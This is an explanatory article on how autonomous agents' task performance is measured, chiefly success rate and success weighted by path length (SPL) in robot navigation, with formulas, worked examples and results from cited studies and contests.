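# Success weighted by path length and other measures of how well a task was done

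## What a success rate measures and what it leaves out

A success rate is the share of attempts at a task that end with the task done. It is the usual headline figure for an autonomous agent, whether a robot crossing a building or a language model filling in web forms. It does not measure how the agent completed the task. Researchers have built other measures for that, mostly in robot navigation, where the extra distance of a bad route is easy to see in metres.

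Two robots in the same building each have to reach a point that is 10 m away along the shortest walkable route. Both arrive on all 100 of their attempts, so both have a success rate of 100%. But the first walks 10 m each time, while the second walks 30 m because it goes in and out of side rooms.

An *episode* is one attempt, from the starting position until the robot stops or runs out of time. Its *trajectory* is the full sequence of states and actions, where a state is the situation of the robot and its surroundings at one moment. The robot's *policy*, usually a trained neural network, is the rule by which it picks its next action. Training adjusts the policy so that it collects more *reward*, a number that the designers assign to events in an episode, such as 1 for arriving and 0 for everything else. The *success criterion* is the test that evaluators apply to a finished episode. It often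 resembles the reward, but evaluators use it only to grade the policy, not to train it.

People who work on language-model agents use slightly different terms. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls an attempt a "trial" and its record a "transcript" or "trajectory", and reserves "outcome" for the final state of the environment. If an agent writes that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

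### When an episode counts as a success

Evaluators must define what counts as reaching the goal before they can grade the route to it. Some early navigation studies ended an episode and scored it as a success once the agent came close enough to its target. Anderson, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents*, advised against this because a robot that passed the goal without recognising it would count as successful. They recommended giving the agent a special action, DONE, and judging its position when it takes that action. An agent that never signals DONE fails, however close it came. By default, the agent must be within twice its own body width of the goal, so a robot 0.2 m wide must be within 0.4 m. Evaluators measure that distance along the shortest walkable route (the *geodesic distance*), so that a robot on the wrong side of a wall does not count as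 close.

Finding an object, such as any chair in an unfamiliar house, needs a few more rules for success. In *ObjectNav Revisited*, Batra, Gokaslan and colleagues (2020) proposed four conditions: the agent signals that it has stopped, it stands somewhere its body can fit, it is within about 1 m of the object's surface, and the object is visible. They suggested starting with a lenient visibility rule that accepts a single pixel of the chair in view, or even lets the evaluator turn the camera for the agent. The efficiency of the path is a separate measure, considered after success.

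These choices change the score a great deal. In *IntentionNav* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2026), simulated agents searched for the right object after receiving an indirect request such as "I need something to warm this food". Three vision-language models each controlled the agent for 2,000 episodes. The agents came within 2 m of the target at some point in 68.7% of episodes but finished within 2 m in only 24.9%. For the same trajectories, the success rate is 12.0% with a radius of 1 m and 34.6% with a radius of 3 m, so a success rate means very little without its criterion.

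### The step limit

The criterion also needs a deadline, because without one a robot that roamed a closed building at random would eventually find its goal. A generous deadline is not much better. The instruction-following system in *HarnessVLN* (2026) moves 0.25 m per forward step and has 500 steps per episode, a limit that *Stubborn* (2022) also gives for the object-search task of the Habitat Challenge, a yearly navigation contest held in simulation. Those 500 steps allow up to 125 m of travel, more than twelve times the distance needed to reach a goal 10 m away. The second robot covers its 30 m in 120 forward steps plus some turns, so it succeeds well within the limit.

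*Evaluating the Transfer of Co-Evolved Communication from 2D to 3D Simulation* (2026) gives the clearest demonstration that a success rate depends on the step limit. The experiment changed only the limit, from 2,000 to 6,000 simulation steps, and ran 300 episodes at each setting. Its two trained agents received no further training between tests. One agent's success rate rose from 15.7% to 52.7% and the other's from 21.0% to 72.7%, roughly in a straight line and with no sign of levelling off. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) shows the same effect with stricter limits, defined by the number of steps allowed beyond the shortest path. A model without prior experience of the tasks succeeded 0% of the time with no extra steps, and its score climbed steadily as the allowance grew to six.

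Higher step limits do not always lead to wandering, because some tasks need the extra steps. In *Odysseys* (2026), a test of long tasks on the web, doubling the limit from 100 to 200 steps raised Claude Opus 4.6's rate of perfect completion from 44.5% to 76.5%, while its score for efficiency per step barely changed (1.06% against 1.08%). The navigation agent in *HarnessVLN* gained much less. Doubling its limit from 500 to 1,000 steps added three points to its success rate of 58.0% and slightly lowered its path-quality scores. In *Learning from Trials and Errors* (2026), household robots scored 51.5% with a limit of 30 steps, which often ran out before they had placed every object. Their score rose at 50 steps but fell slightly at 100, which the paper attributes to accumulating mistakes.

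A single step limit for every task will probably be wrong for some of them. One remedy is to set the limit according to the task. *Attributing Agentic Failure in Reasoning Vision-Language Models with Interactive 2D Environments* (2026) allows three times the fewest actions that can solve each maze, in a pool where that minimum ranges from 9 to 106. This is much tighter than allowing 500 steps for everything, but the second robot would still pass, on its last permitted step, if it never had to turn. A step limit is in effect a crude measure of efficiency that gives the same score to every successful path within the limit.

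### Why one success cannot outscore another

The general point takes one line of algebra. Write S(τ) for the score of a trajectory τ: 1 if it meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The success rate over N episodes is the average

SR = (S(τ₁) + S(τ₂) + … + S(τ_N)) / N.

Every successful episode counts as 1 toward a success rate, so the rate doesn't distinguish between successes that differ in path length, time, energy use, scraped furniture, or anything else the success criterion omits. If two robots are equally likely to succeed, running each 10,000 times instead of 100 would estimate their success rates more precisely but wouldn't reveal that one takes longer routes. Evaluators can add such a factor to the criterion, for example by failing any episode with a collision, but it is then recorded only as a pass or a fail.

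*Offline Preference-Based Trajectory Evaluation* (Diaz, 2026) measures how often success rate fails to distinguish two models on the same task. It uses recorded runs from five families of benchmarks, including text adventures, office work and software repair, with 12 to 54 models per dataset. Under success rate, 74.9% of the pairwise comparisons are ties. Diaz's alternative is to judge which of two trajectories is preferable without scoring each one first. In the most conservative version, a success beats a failure, the earlier of two successes wins, and of two failures, the one that got further wins. Ties drop to about 35% under this rule and two related ones.

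Not all of that improvement concerns path quality, because two failures also count as a tie. Diaz's other figures allow a rough split. Dividing each success by the length of its trajectory, a simplified form of success weighted by path length (SPL), can only break ties between two successes, and it lowers the tie rate to 63.4%. Giving credit for partial progress can only break ties between two failures, and it lowers the rate to 49.7%. By subtraction, around 11% of all comparisons are between two successes of different length, and around 25% are between two failures with different amounts of progress. Most of the lost information is therefore about failures, but the balance should shift as agents improve, since the only ties left once every agent succeeds are between successes. Diaz also finds that success rate separates models best on tasks of middling difficulty and does so poorly on tasks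 where nearly all of them fail or nearly all succeed.

Having fewer ties is useful only if the differences that break them are not noise. Diaz compared pairs of runs by the same model and found no false differences under any of the measures. Diaz also tested small simulated worlds with an optimal policy and copies of it degraded by increasing amounts of random noise, so the correct order was known in advance. Success rate recovered 12.8% of the correct pairwise orderings, while the trajectory preferences recovered more than 94%. This test somewhat favors the preferences because many of its agents reach the goal and differ only in how they do it, and Diaz acknowledges that testing on real agentic systems is still needed. The preferences also assume that sooner is better, which Diaz acknowledges is not true in every domain.

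### Evidence from robots and web agents

In *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026) tested five navigation models that steer by camera alone, using a tracked robot and a four-legged one in five places, including an office and a snowy car park. In each place, a person first drove the robot along a reference route, and the model then had to follow the photographs taken on the way. Each setting had 3 to 10 trials.

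A test on a staircase, with a reference route of 6.25 m, came close to the two-robot example. All four models signalled that they had reached the goal in 3 trials out of 3. Three of them walked between 6.4 and 6.6 m on average, and the fourth, NaviBridger, walked 12.9 m. The comparison is imperfect because a goal signal is only the model's own estimate that it has arrived. NaviBridger finished 1.5 m from the goal on average, with a wide spread, so some of its three runs might have failed under a strict distance threshold. The signal was further off in a car park, where four models again signalled the goal 3 times out of 3, but two of them were on average about 10 m short of it on a route of 19 m.

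On a loop through the office, NaviBridger hit something in 9 of 10 trials and another model, ViNT, in 1 of 10. Guerrier and colleagues argue that success rates hide such differences, and in general they can. In this experiment, though, the first contact ended the trial, so the success counts reflected the collisions. NaviBridger had a goal signal in 1 of 10 trials and ViNT in 9 of 10. These counts alone don't show that collisions caused the failures.

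For web agents, path length can be counted in clicks instead of metres. Chung, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, built ten imitation websites that log what each click accomplishes, and gave six agents 1,800 tasks with at most 50 turns for each. Three small agents had similar success rates, at 34.4%, 35.7% and 37.1%, but used 28.3, 18.9 and 35.0 interface steps per task respectively. They also had different weaknesses. The third found the right item more often than the first (49.2% against 43.3%) but, having found it, completed the task less often (73.9% against 78.6%).

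Because roughly two thirds of the tasks ended in failure, those step averages probably reflect how the agents fail more than how they succeed. Individual cases are better evidence that successful runs can differ in efficiency. On one e-mail task, two agents both starred the correct message, one after 3 actions and the other after 14. On a shopping task, an agent typed two product names run together into the search box, got no results, returned to the home page and eventually succeeded in 13 actions when 9 would have been enough. Chung and colleagues also count a run as a success if it reaches the right item with enough information but stops just short of the final click, so the success rate also depends on how success is defined.

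### The case for reporting it anyway

Success rate still has advantages. It needs only a check at the end of the episode, whereas a measure of path quality usually needs a reference path as well. A simulator can compute the shortest route from its map, but nobody knows the shortest route for most errands on the open web. Anthropic describes automatic pass-or-fail checks as fast, low-cost, objective and reproducible, but warns that checks which expect one particular pattern can fail valid variations. In one flight-booking test, Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and failed the evaluation as written, although its solution was better for the customer. The fixed criterion was at fault, and prescribing the route as well would add more places for the same fault. Success rate is also stable. In Diaz's data, removing a single task never reversed the order of two models ranked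 by success rate, and could at worst produce a tie.

For many jobs, people care only about the outcome. If a program files a form overnight, it hardly matters whether it opened nine pages or thirteen. Measuring consistency may add more to the success rate there than counting steps. Anthropic points out that an agent that succeeds in 75% of single trials has only about a 42% chance of succeeding in three out of three.

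When the route matters, evaluators can report the average number of steps next to the success rate. Anthropic's sample evaluations similarly track turns and tokens alongside pass-or-fail checks. But two separate averages can mislead, as a five-task example from Diaz shows. Agent A solves all five tasks in an average of 7.2 steps, and agent B solves four in an average of 7.75, so A looks better on both measures. But B is faster than A on all four tasks it solves. The task B fails is very short, so it lowers A's average and isn't counted in B's.

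## Success weighted by path length: definition and worked examples

Success weighted by path length (SPL) combines success and path length within each episode, before averaging. A success along the shortest route scores 1, a success along a route twice as long scores 0.5, and a failure scores 0. Of the two robots that always reached a goal 10 m away, the one that took the direct route has an SPL of 1 and the one that walked 30 m has an SPL of one third.

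### Why a working group proposed it

By 2018, navigation studies used such different methods that their results were hard to compare. Some tested an agent in a building it had never been in, while others first trained it in the test building for days or weeks. Some also gave the agent perfect knowledge of its own movements. Anderson and colleagues, a working group of eleven researchers from universities and company laboratories, set out to agree on common methods. They followed the example of computer vision, where shared tasks and scoring rules had led to fast progress.

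The group wanted one headline number that was simple enough to interpret, although navigation has several aspects worth measuring, such as how close the agent got and how long it took. Two of its other recommendations, the DONE signal and geodesic distance, also matter for SPL. The DONE signal marks the end of the path to be measured, and geodesic distance makes the comparison fair. If a goal is 2 m away through a wall but 10 m away on foot, a robot that walks those 10 m has taken the shortest possible route, yet it would score only 0.2 if SPL used straight-line distance.

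### The formula and five episodes

For N episodes, the formula is

SPL = (S₁e₁ + S₂e₂ + … + S_N e_N) / N, where eᵢ = ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ).

Sᵢ is 1 if episode i succeeded and 0 if it failed, as in the success rate. ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest walkable path from the start to the goal, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. The path's efficiency, eᵢ, is ℓᵢ divided by the larger of pᵢ and ℓᵢ, so it can never exceed 1.

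The following five invented episodes cover the main cases.

| Episode | Shortest path ℓ (m) | Path taken p (m) | Success S | Efficiency e | Score S × e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 5 | 4.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 12 | 16 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

The scores add up to 3.25, so SPL is 3.25 / 5 = 0.65. Four of the five episodes succeeded, so the success rate is 0.80. Episode 4 scores 0 because it failed, even though the robot walked exactly the length of the shortest path. It may have gone the wrong way or never signalled DONE.

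In episode 3, the robot's path (4.8 m) is shorter than the shortest-path length ℓ (5 m) because ℓ is measured to the goal point, while the robot only has to stop near it. With a success radius of 0.4 m, it could have succeeded after 4.6 m. Without the maximum in the denominator, this episode would score 5 / 4.8 = 1.04, and stopping early in some episodes would make up for detours in others.

Evaluators can also avoid this problem by changing the reference path. For robots that search for objects, Batra and colleagues measure the shortest path only to the nearest spot where stopping would count as a success. Under that rule, the reference path in episode 3 would be 4.6 m, and the robot's 4.8 m path would score 0.96. If a house has several chairs, the reference path leads to the one nearest the start, so a robot that finds a more distant chair succeeds but gets a low score. SPL scores from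 two studies may therefore be based on different definitions of the shortest path.

### Success rate times efficiency

SPL is the product of two simpler quantities. Suppose that K of the N episodes succeed. Failures add nothing to the sum, so

SPL = (sum of e over the K successes) / N = (K / N) × (sum of e over the K successes) / K.

The first factor is the success rate and the second is the mean efficiency of the successful episodes. In the example, the four successes have efficiencies of 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, which average 0.8125, and 0.80 × 0.8125 = 0.65. (If every episode fails, the mean efficiency is undefined and SPL is simply 0.)

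Because SPL is the product of the success rate and the mean efficiency of successful episodes, very different agents can have the same SPL. An agent that succeeds in 90% of episodes with a mean efficiency of 0.6 has an SPL of 0.54, and so does an agent that succeeds in 60% of episodes with a mean efficiency of 0.9. Over 100 errands, the first agent fails 10 times and takes long detours on the rest, while the second fails 40 times but takes nearly direct routes when it succeeds. Most people would want the first agent to deliver medicine. The second might suit a job where batteries are small and a person can easily take over a failed errand.

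Anderson and colleagues gave two similar examples when they introduced the measure. An agent that takes perfect paths but succeeds half the time scores 0.5, as does one that always succeeds but takes paths twice as long as necessary. *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (Ramakrishnan, Al-Halah and Grauman, 2020) reports a real case from the 2020 Habitat Challenge. The second-placed team had a higher SPL than the third-placed team (14.6% against 13.2%) but succeeded in fewer episodes (19.2% against 25.3%). Dividing SPL by success rate gives mean efficiencies of about 0.76 for the second team and 0.52 for the third. Ranking the second team higher was right only if its shorter paths outweighed its additional failures.

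Evaluators should therefore always report the success rate beside SPL, so that readers can divide SPL by it to get the mean efficiency. From an SPL of 0.54 alone, readers can tell only that the success rate is between 54% and 100%.

Even with both numbers, the efficiencies of two agents are not quite comparable, because each is averaged over only the episodes that agent completed, as in Diaz's five-task example. For the same reason, SPL can rise without any improvement in paths. If an agent turns a failure into a success by wandering 125 m to a goal 10 m away, that episode's score rises from 0 to 0.08, so SPL rises slightly while mean efficiency will usually fall. Publishing per-episode results would solve this, because readers could compare paths on the episodes that both agents completed.

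### What the working group wanted beside it

Anderson and colleagues recommended SPL as the primary measure of navigation, but they also encouraged researchers to report others with it. They suggested six:

- The success rate as a function of how far the agent travelled relative to the shortest path. In the five episodes above, the robot finished two without any excess distance, three with at most a third extra, and four with at most double.
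- The distance left to the goal when the episode ends, either in metres or as a fraction of the shortest path. This separates a near miss from a robot that never left the start.
- SPL recalculated for a range of success radii, which would reveal a score that depends on a generous one.
- The distribution of path efficiency, since a mean of 0.8 could come from uniformly decent paths or from a mixture of perfect and terrible ones.
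- The number of infractions, such as contacts with obstacles.
- The time and energy that the robot spends carrying out its path.

The first four give more detail about success and distance, which SPL already combines, but ℓ, p and S don't determine infractions, time or energy. A robot that scrapes a cabinet while following the shortest path to its goal still scores a perfect 1. SPL was therefore not proposed as a complete measure of path quality.

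### From 0.948 to 0.21 and back to 0.74

The working group called SPL "a rather stringent measure" and expected 0.5 to be a good score in reasonably complex buildings that were new to the agent. It suggested testing people on each dataset to get a more reliable standard.

Scores passed 0.5 within a year. AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2019*, the first of the yearly contests, adopted the group's task of reaching a point given by its coordinates and ranked teams by SPL. The best team with only a colour camera scored 0.805. The best team with a depth camera as well scored 0.948 (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022, *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop*). Very high scores are much less ambiguous than middling ones because neither factor of SPL can exceed 1. To score 0.948, a team must have had a success rate and a mean efficiency of at least 94.8% each.

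The 2019 agents had an unrealistic advantage because a sensor gave them their exact position. For 2020, the organisers removed that sensor, added noise to the camera and motors, and stopped the simulated robot from sliding along walls. The winning system, by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, had an SPL of 0.21. DD-PPO, which had reached 0.96 in noise-free tests after training on 2.5 billion frames, scored 0.

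The scores of 0.948 and 0.21 come from different tests, so the fall between them doesn't measure a loss of skill. Besides the noise, the robot's body was wider in 2020, which made many of the 2019 episodes impossible, as AI Habitat's *Habitat Challenge 2020* explains. The 2020 winner succeeded in 27.5% of episodes, and its mean efficiency on those was about 0.76, so most of the lost SPL came from failures rather than long routes.

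Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022), in *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, describe the system that topped the 2021 contest. Because the robot had no position sensor, they trained a separate network to estimate its movement by comparing successive camera images.

| Contest winner | Success rate | SPL | Mean efficiency (SPL ÷ success rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019, depth camera, exact position | at least 94.8% | 94.8% | at least 94.8% |
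| 2020, noisy sensors and motors | 27.5% | 20.9% | 76% |
| 2021, noisy sensors and motors | 94% | 74% | 79% |

Most of the improvement between 2020 and 2021 was in success rather than efficiency. The same was true during the development of the 2021 system. Partsey and colleagues raised its success rate on validation episodes from 64% to 96% and its SPL from 52% to 77%. Dividing SPL by success rate gives a mean efficiency of about 0.81 before the changes and 0.80 after them. The routes may still have improved on some episodes, since the later successes probably include harder ones, but the higher SPL isn't evidence that they did.

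Deitke and colleagues wrote that the noisy version was "considered solved, and discontinued" after the 2021 result, because even an agent with perfect knowledge of its position could reach an SPL of at most 0.76, only slightly above the winner's 0.74. But Partsey and colleagues were more cautious and wrote that their system did not solve the task. On the validation episodes, their system scored 77%, an agent with perfect position information scored 80%, and a planner that also had the full map scored 84%.

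How close the winner came to the upper limit on SPL depends on which limit one uses, but all of them are well below 1. Noisy motors push a robot off the shortest path, which often runs close to obstacles, and after hitting one the robot has to back away and travel farther. An SPL of 0.74 would have been poor in the 2019 contest but was close to the practical limit in 2021.

The task was "solved" only in simulation. When Partsey and colleagues put their agent on a physical robot without further training, it succeeded in one of nine episodes (11%), so its SPL was at most 0.11. On average it covered 92% of the distance to the goal, and its main difficulty was stopping within the success radius.

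### Where SPL stands in 2026

SPL has remained a standard measure in simulated navigation. AI Habitat's documentation of its *SPL class* lists it among the simulator's built-in measures, so researchers can report it without writing their own code. *FiLM-Nav* (2025), which describes an object-search system, calls SPL the primary ranking metric of the Habitat contests and argues that efficiency matters because robots have limited time, energy and computing power. That is a good argument for measuring efficiency, but it supports SPL only to the extent that robots use more of these resources on longer paths.

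Some researchers now also report a version of SPL that uses a different reference path. *StopWatch* (2026), another object-search paper, argues that the shortest path assumes the agent already knows where the object is, which is never true when it has to search. Its additional measure replaces ℓ with the distance travelled by an expert program that explores the same building by heading for the edge of the area it has mapped. The paper's system comes first on both measures and on success rate in all three benchmarks, so the choice of reference path did not change which system won, though it could in a closer contest.

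The fullest recent account is *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (Wang, Sheng and colleagues, July 2026). It covers robots that follow written directions, such as going towards the kitchen and stopping near the sink. The survey calls SPL "a key metric" because SPL covers both success and efficiency, and describes a variant for tasks in which the robot must identify an object at the end of its route.

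The survey's simulation results show how closely SPL can follow the success rate. NavGPT, a navigation system built on a language model, had a success rate of 34% and an SPL of 29%. Its fine-tuned successor, NavGPT-2, reached 72% and 61%. Mean efficiency was about 0.85 for both. As with the 2021 Habitat winner, SPL still worked as a ranking measure, but it added almost no information beyond the success rate.

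Wang and colleagues also tested two leading systems on a wheeled robot in ten real places, including a library, a café and a garden, with 100 episodes for each system. JanusVLN, which chooses movements directly from a single camera's images, succeeded in 61% of episodes in simulation but only 22% on the robot. CLASH, which picks intermediate points and uses a separate controller to drive to them, succeeded in 66% in simulation and 51% on the robot. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the two designs, as the survey acknowledges, because CLASH also had a panoramic camera and a laser scanner.

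For these physical trials, the survey's analysis relies on measures other than SPL. One is the collision rate, which was 51% for JanusVLN and 7% for CLASH. Another is a stricter success rate, which requires the robot to stop within 3 m of the target and in a place that fits the instruction. If the instruction is to stop outside a door, a robot that stops just inside it passes the ordinary test but fails the strict one. Under the stricter rule, CLASH's success rate fell from 51% to 37%, and JanusVLN's fell from 22% to 17%.

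The survey also counts how often the robot came within 3 m of the target at any point, which CLASH did in 67% of episodes. So in about 16% of episodes, it reached the right area but failed to stop there. SPL would score those episodes 0, the same as an episode that ended in a collision after a few steps.

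## Statistical and comparative faults of SPL

Batra and colleagues kept SPL as the measure in their 2020 rules for object search, but they listed its known faults, which they thought specialists understood better than everyone else. One is that SPL does not count turning on the spot. The others concern the score's statistical properties and its use in comparisons.

### Near misses and SoftSPL

SPL gives every failed episode a score of 0. In Batra and colleagues' example, an agent that travels 30 m towards its goal and stops just outside the success radius gets the same score as one that never leaves the start.

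Datta, Maksymets and colleagues (2020), in *Integrating Egocentric Localization for More Realistic Point-Goal Navigation Agents*, proposed a variant called SoftSPL. It replaces the success indicator with the fraction of the distance that the agent has covered:

SoftSPLᵢ = (1 − dᵢ / ℓᵢ) × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ),

where dᵢ is the walkable distance still left to the goal when the episode ends. An agent that walks directly towards a goal 30 m away and stops 1.1 m short scores 0.96, and the one that never moved still scores 0.

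A SoftSPL score can be negative. If a robot starts 2 m from its goal and walks 4 m in the wrong direction, it ends 6 m away, so its progress is 1 − 6/2 = −2 and its efficiency is 2/4. Multiplying these gives a score of −1, which cancels out a perfect score from another episode when the two are averaged. *Teledrive* (2024), which describes a telepresence robot, divides the final distance dᵢ by the larger of dᵢ and the starting distance ℓᵢ, so progress never falls below 0. Two SoftSPL scores may therefore follow different formulas. The measure is still in use. AI Habitat's *SoftSPL* page documents it as part of the simulator's code, and *SimWorld Studio* (2026) reports it with success rate and SPL.

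SoftSPL drops the success criterion. A robot that always walks straight towards the goal but stops halfway never reaches it, yet scores 0.5, the same as one that always arrives by a route twice as long as necessary. *Realistic PointGoal Navigation via Auxiliary Losses and Information Bottleneck* (2021) makes the related point that SoftSPL removes SPL's strict requirement for an agent to know where it is when it stops.

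Results from Datta and colleagues show how far the two measures can diverge. Their "classic" agent is a hand-built system that makes a map and plans a path on it, but takes a random action about one time in ten in case it is stuck. The other agents are trained networks. One has no information about its own position, and another estimates its movement from successive camera images.

| Agent | Motors | Success rate | SPL | SoftSPL |
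|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained, no position information | Noise-free | 9.9% | 0.096 | 0.726 |
| Classic | Noise-free | 70.8% | 0.478 | 0.584 |
| Trained, estimates its movement | Noisy | 6.0% | 0.047 | 0.576 |
| Classic | Noisy | 70.0% | 0.267 | 0.301 |

In both settings, SoftSPL ranks an agent that fails at least nine times out of ten above one that succeeds seven times out of ten. This makes it hard to defend as a headline score, but it is more useful as a diagnosis. The agent without position information ended 1.57 m from the goal on average, with a success radius of 0.2 m, and a similar agent that always knew its exact position succeeded in 94.8% of episodes. So the low success rate came from not knowing when to stop, and the agent's steering was fine, as its SoftSPL score suggested.

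The choice of measure also affects rankings. Datta and colleagues' entry came second in the 2020 Habitat Challenge with an SPL of 0.146, but it had the highest SoftSPL of any team, at 0.596.

SoftSPL also fails to show when an agent reaches the goal area and then leaves, because it measures progress only by where the agent stops. *StopWatch* describes a search for a flower vase in which a navigation model called LightNav-0 came within 0.25 m of the vase at step 40, turned away, and stopped 7.4 m from it at step 280. This is a common problem. One policy in the paper came within 0.25 m of its goal in 76% of episodes but succeeded in only 52%. When the researchers gave the same policy a list of the objects in view and the distance to the goal at every step, its success rate rose to 89%. Reporting how often an agent reaches the goal area alongside how often it succeeds reveals this fault more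 clearly than SoftSPL does.

### How noisy the score is

Batra and colleagues also warn that SPL has high variance. They imagine a robot that follows nearly the same path in every episode, but whose imprecise motors make it stop sometimes just inside the success radius and sometimes just outside. Its score therefore jumps between 0 and some high value.

The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that every path has efficiency c and that each episode succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. An episode's score X is then c with probability p and 0 otherwise, so its mean is cp, the mean of X² is c²p, and

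Var(X) = c²p − (cp)² = c²p(1 − p).

Averaging SPL over N episodes divides the variance of a single episode's score by N. With c = 0.9, p = 0.5 and N = 100, the variance of the average is 0.81 × 0.25 / 100 = 0.002025, so the standard error is 0.045. The expected SPL is 0.45, so about 95% of such tests would give a score between 0.36 and 0.54.

Batra and colleagues print a different formula, p(1 − p) times the square of the average SPL, which in this example gives 0.25 × 0.45² = 0.051. The correct variance is 0.2025 for one episode and 0.002025 for the average. Average SPL already includes the success probability, so squaring it adds an unwanted factor of p², and the formula also lacks the division by N. With average efficiency in place of average SPL, it would be correct for a single episode. The slip doesn't undermine their advice to test on many episodes, though the printed formula, taken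 literally, implies that extra episodes don't help.

It is also a little unfair to blame SPL for the noise. In the same example, the success rate has a standard error of 0.05 on a mean of 0.5, which is 10% of its value, and SPL's 0.045 is 10% of 0.45. All of the noise comes from the pass-or-fail criterion. When efficiency varies between successes, with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the variance of one episode becomes

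μ²p(1 − p) + pσ².

A standard deviation of 0.2 would raise the standard error only from 0.045 to 0.047.

Detecting small differences still takes many episodes. Two agents like this one would each need about 650 independent episodes for a gap of 0.05 between them to be twice its standard error. Running both agents on the same episodes usually reduces that number, because some of the variation in difficulty cancels out.

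Tests of expensive models are often much smaller. In *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controlled a simulated robot for 50 object searches in each of two collections of scanned buildings. It found the object 28 times in the first collection, MP3D, with an SPL of 22.4%, and 41 times in the second, HM3D, with an SPL of 43.7%. Even if Astra were equally efficient in every successful search, the standard error of each score would be nearly 3 percentage points, so the MP3D score is uncertain by at least about 5.5 points either way. The 21-point gap between the collections is too large to attribute to chance, but it doesn't mean Astra searches better in HM3D buildings.

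### Scores from different datasets

Because SPL uses a ratio of lengths, the same detour lowers the score more on a short path than on a long one. An extra metre on a 2 m path gives an efficiency of 2/3, or 0.67, while on a 20 m path it gives 20/21, or 0.95. For this reason, Batra and colleagues say that evaluators cannot use SPL to compare results from datasets with very different path lengths, or from different parts of one dataset.

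How unfair this is depends on where the extra distance comes from. If a robot looks into one unnecessary side room for every 10 m of corridor, the extra distance grows with the length of the trip, so the ratio is the same for short and long trips. But some waste is roughly constant, such as circling the first room to find the door, and it lowers the ratio far more on a short trip. Real agents probably waste distance in both ways.

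Differences between datasets can also affect SPL in opposite directions. *EffiNav* (Yin and Ma, 2026) compares two object-search datasets, HM3D and OVON, whose shortest paths average 7.60 m and 5.81 m. An extra metre on paths of these lengths gives efficiencies of 0.88 and 0.85, which makes OVON slightly stricter. However, many OVON goals are within 4 m of the start, and an agent can often see an object within 3 m without taking a step, so it can walk straight there. OVON also has far more kinds of object, which makes the goal harder to recognise. No correction for path length would account for all these differences, and *EffiNav* recommends testing on both datasets.

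The fault is easier to handle within one dataset. Two agents that attempt the same episodes face the same shortest paths, so their scores are comparable. Reporting SPL separately for short, medium and long paths would also show whether an agent has a weakness on one of them that isn't visible in its average.

### A perfect score that nobody can reach

An SPL of 1 is possible in principle for a robot that has a map and knows where its goal is, but usually not for a robot that has to search, because the reference path depends on knowledge that the searching robot lacks.

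Suppose that an object is equally likely to be 5 m to the left or 5 m to the right, and that the robot has to walk all the way to one of the places to see whether the object is there. Half the time it guesses correctly, walks 5 m and scores 1. Otherwise it walks 5 m, returns to the start and walks another 5 m, so it covers 15 m and scores 1/3. Its average is 0.67, and no strategy can do better. With more places to look, the limit falls further. If k corridors of equal length meet at the start, the object turns up in the i-th corridor tried after a walk 2i − 1 times as long as necessary. The best possible average is then

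(1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … + 1/(2k − 1)) / k,

which is 0.51 for three corridors and 0.42 for four.

This lowers everyone's scores and can also change rankings, because SPL can give a higher score to the less efficient way to search. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the object is 2 m to the left and an 80% chance that it is 10 m to the right.

| Search order | Average distance walked | Average SPL |
|---|---|---|
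| Left (near) first | 11.6 m | 0.77 |
| Right (far) first | 12.4 m | 0.82 |

Looking in the nearby place first saves distance on average, but the opposite order gets a higher SPL because an episode can lose at most 1 point, however long the detour. A robot that walks 22 m to an object 2 m from its start wastes 20 m but loses only 0.91 points. If battery use matters most, average distance is the better measure here.

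Testing people, as Anderson and colleagues suggested, gives a more realistic standard than a perfect score of 1. Ramrakhya, Undersander and colleagues (2022) did this on a large scale in *Habitat-Web*, paying online workers to steer a simulated robot through unfamiliar houses in a web browser. On the validation episodes of the Habitat object-search task, people found the object 93.7% of the time but had an SPL of 42.5%. Dividing SPL by the success rate gives a mean efficiency of about 0.45 in successful episodes. The working group's guess that 0.5 would be a good score was therefore too demanding for this task, since ordinary people score lower.

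People took longer routes because they had to look around. On the training episodes, they averaged 243 steps, compared with 67 for a program that followed the shortest path. They also saw about twice as much of the building. Their SPL was 39.9%, compared with 94.9% for the program.

Human scores make machine scores easier to interpret. The winner of the 2021 Habitat object-search contest had an SPL of 7.9%, which is far below the maximum of 100% but nearly a fifth of the human score. The average person is not the best possible searcher, though, so a machine could exceed the human score and still have plenty of room to improve. The comparison is also uneven. The workers saw only a colour image, while the artificial agents also had a depth camera and knew their exact position. The workers' instructions were to "find and go to" the object, with no mention of taking a short route.

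Evaluators could also use the path of an exploring program as the reference. This would remove the advantage of knowing where the object is, but it would make the score depend on how that particular program searches.

### Efficiency averaged over successes

GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 56% of its 50 MP3D episodes, which come from the same collection of buildings as the human validation tests, where people succeeded in 93.7%. Mean efficiency was closer, at 0.40 for Astra and 0.45 for people, but the human average includes nearly every episode, while Astra's includes only the 28 that it solved. If those were mostly the easy ones, the similar averages don't show that Astra searches almost as economically as people do.

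This problem affects any efficiency measure that leaves out failures. Yin and Ma call SPL divided by success rate "Normalized Efficiency on Successes" and present it as a pure measure of efficiency.

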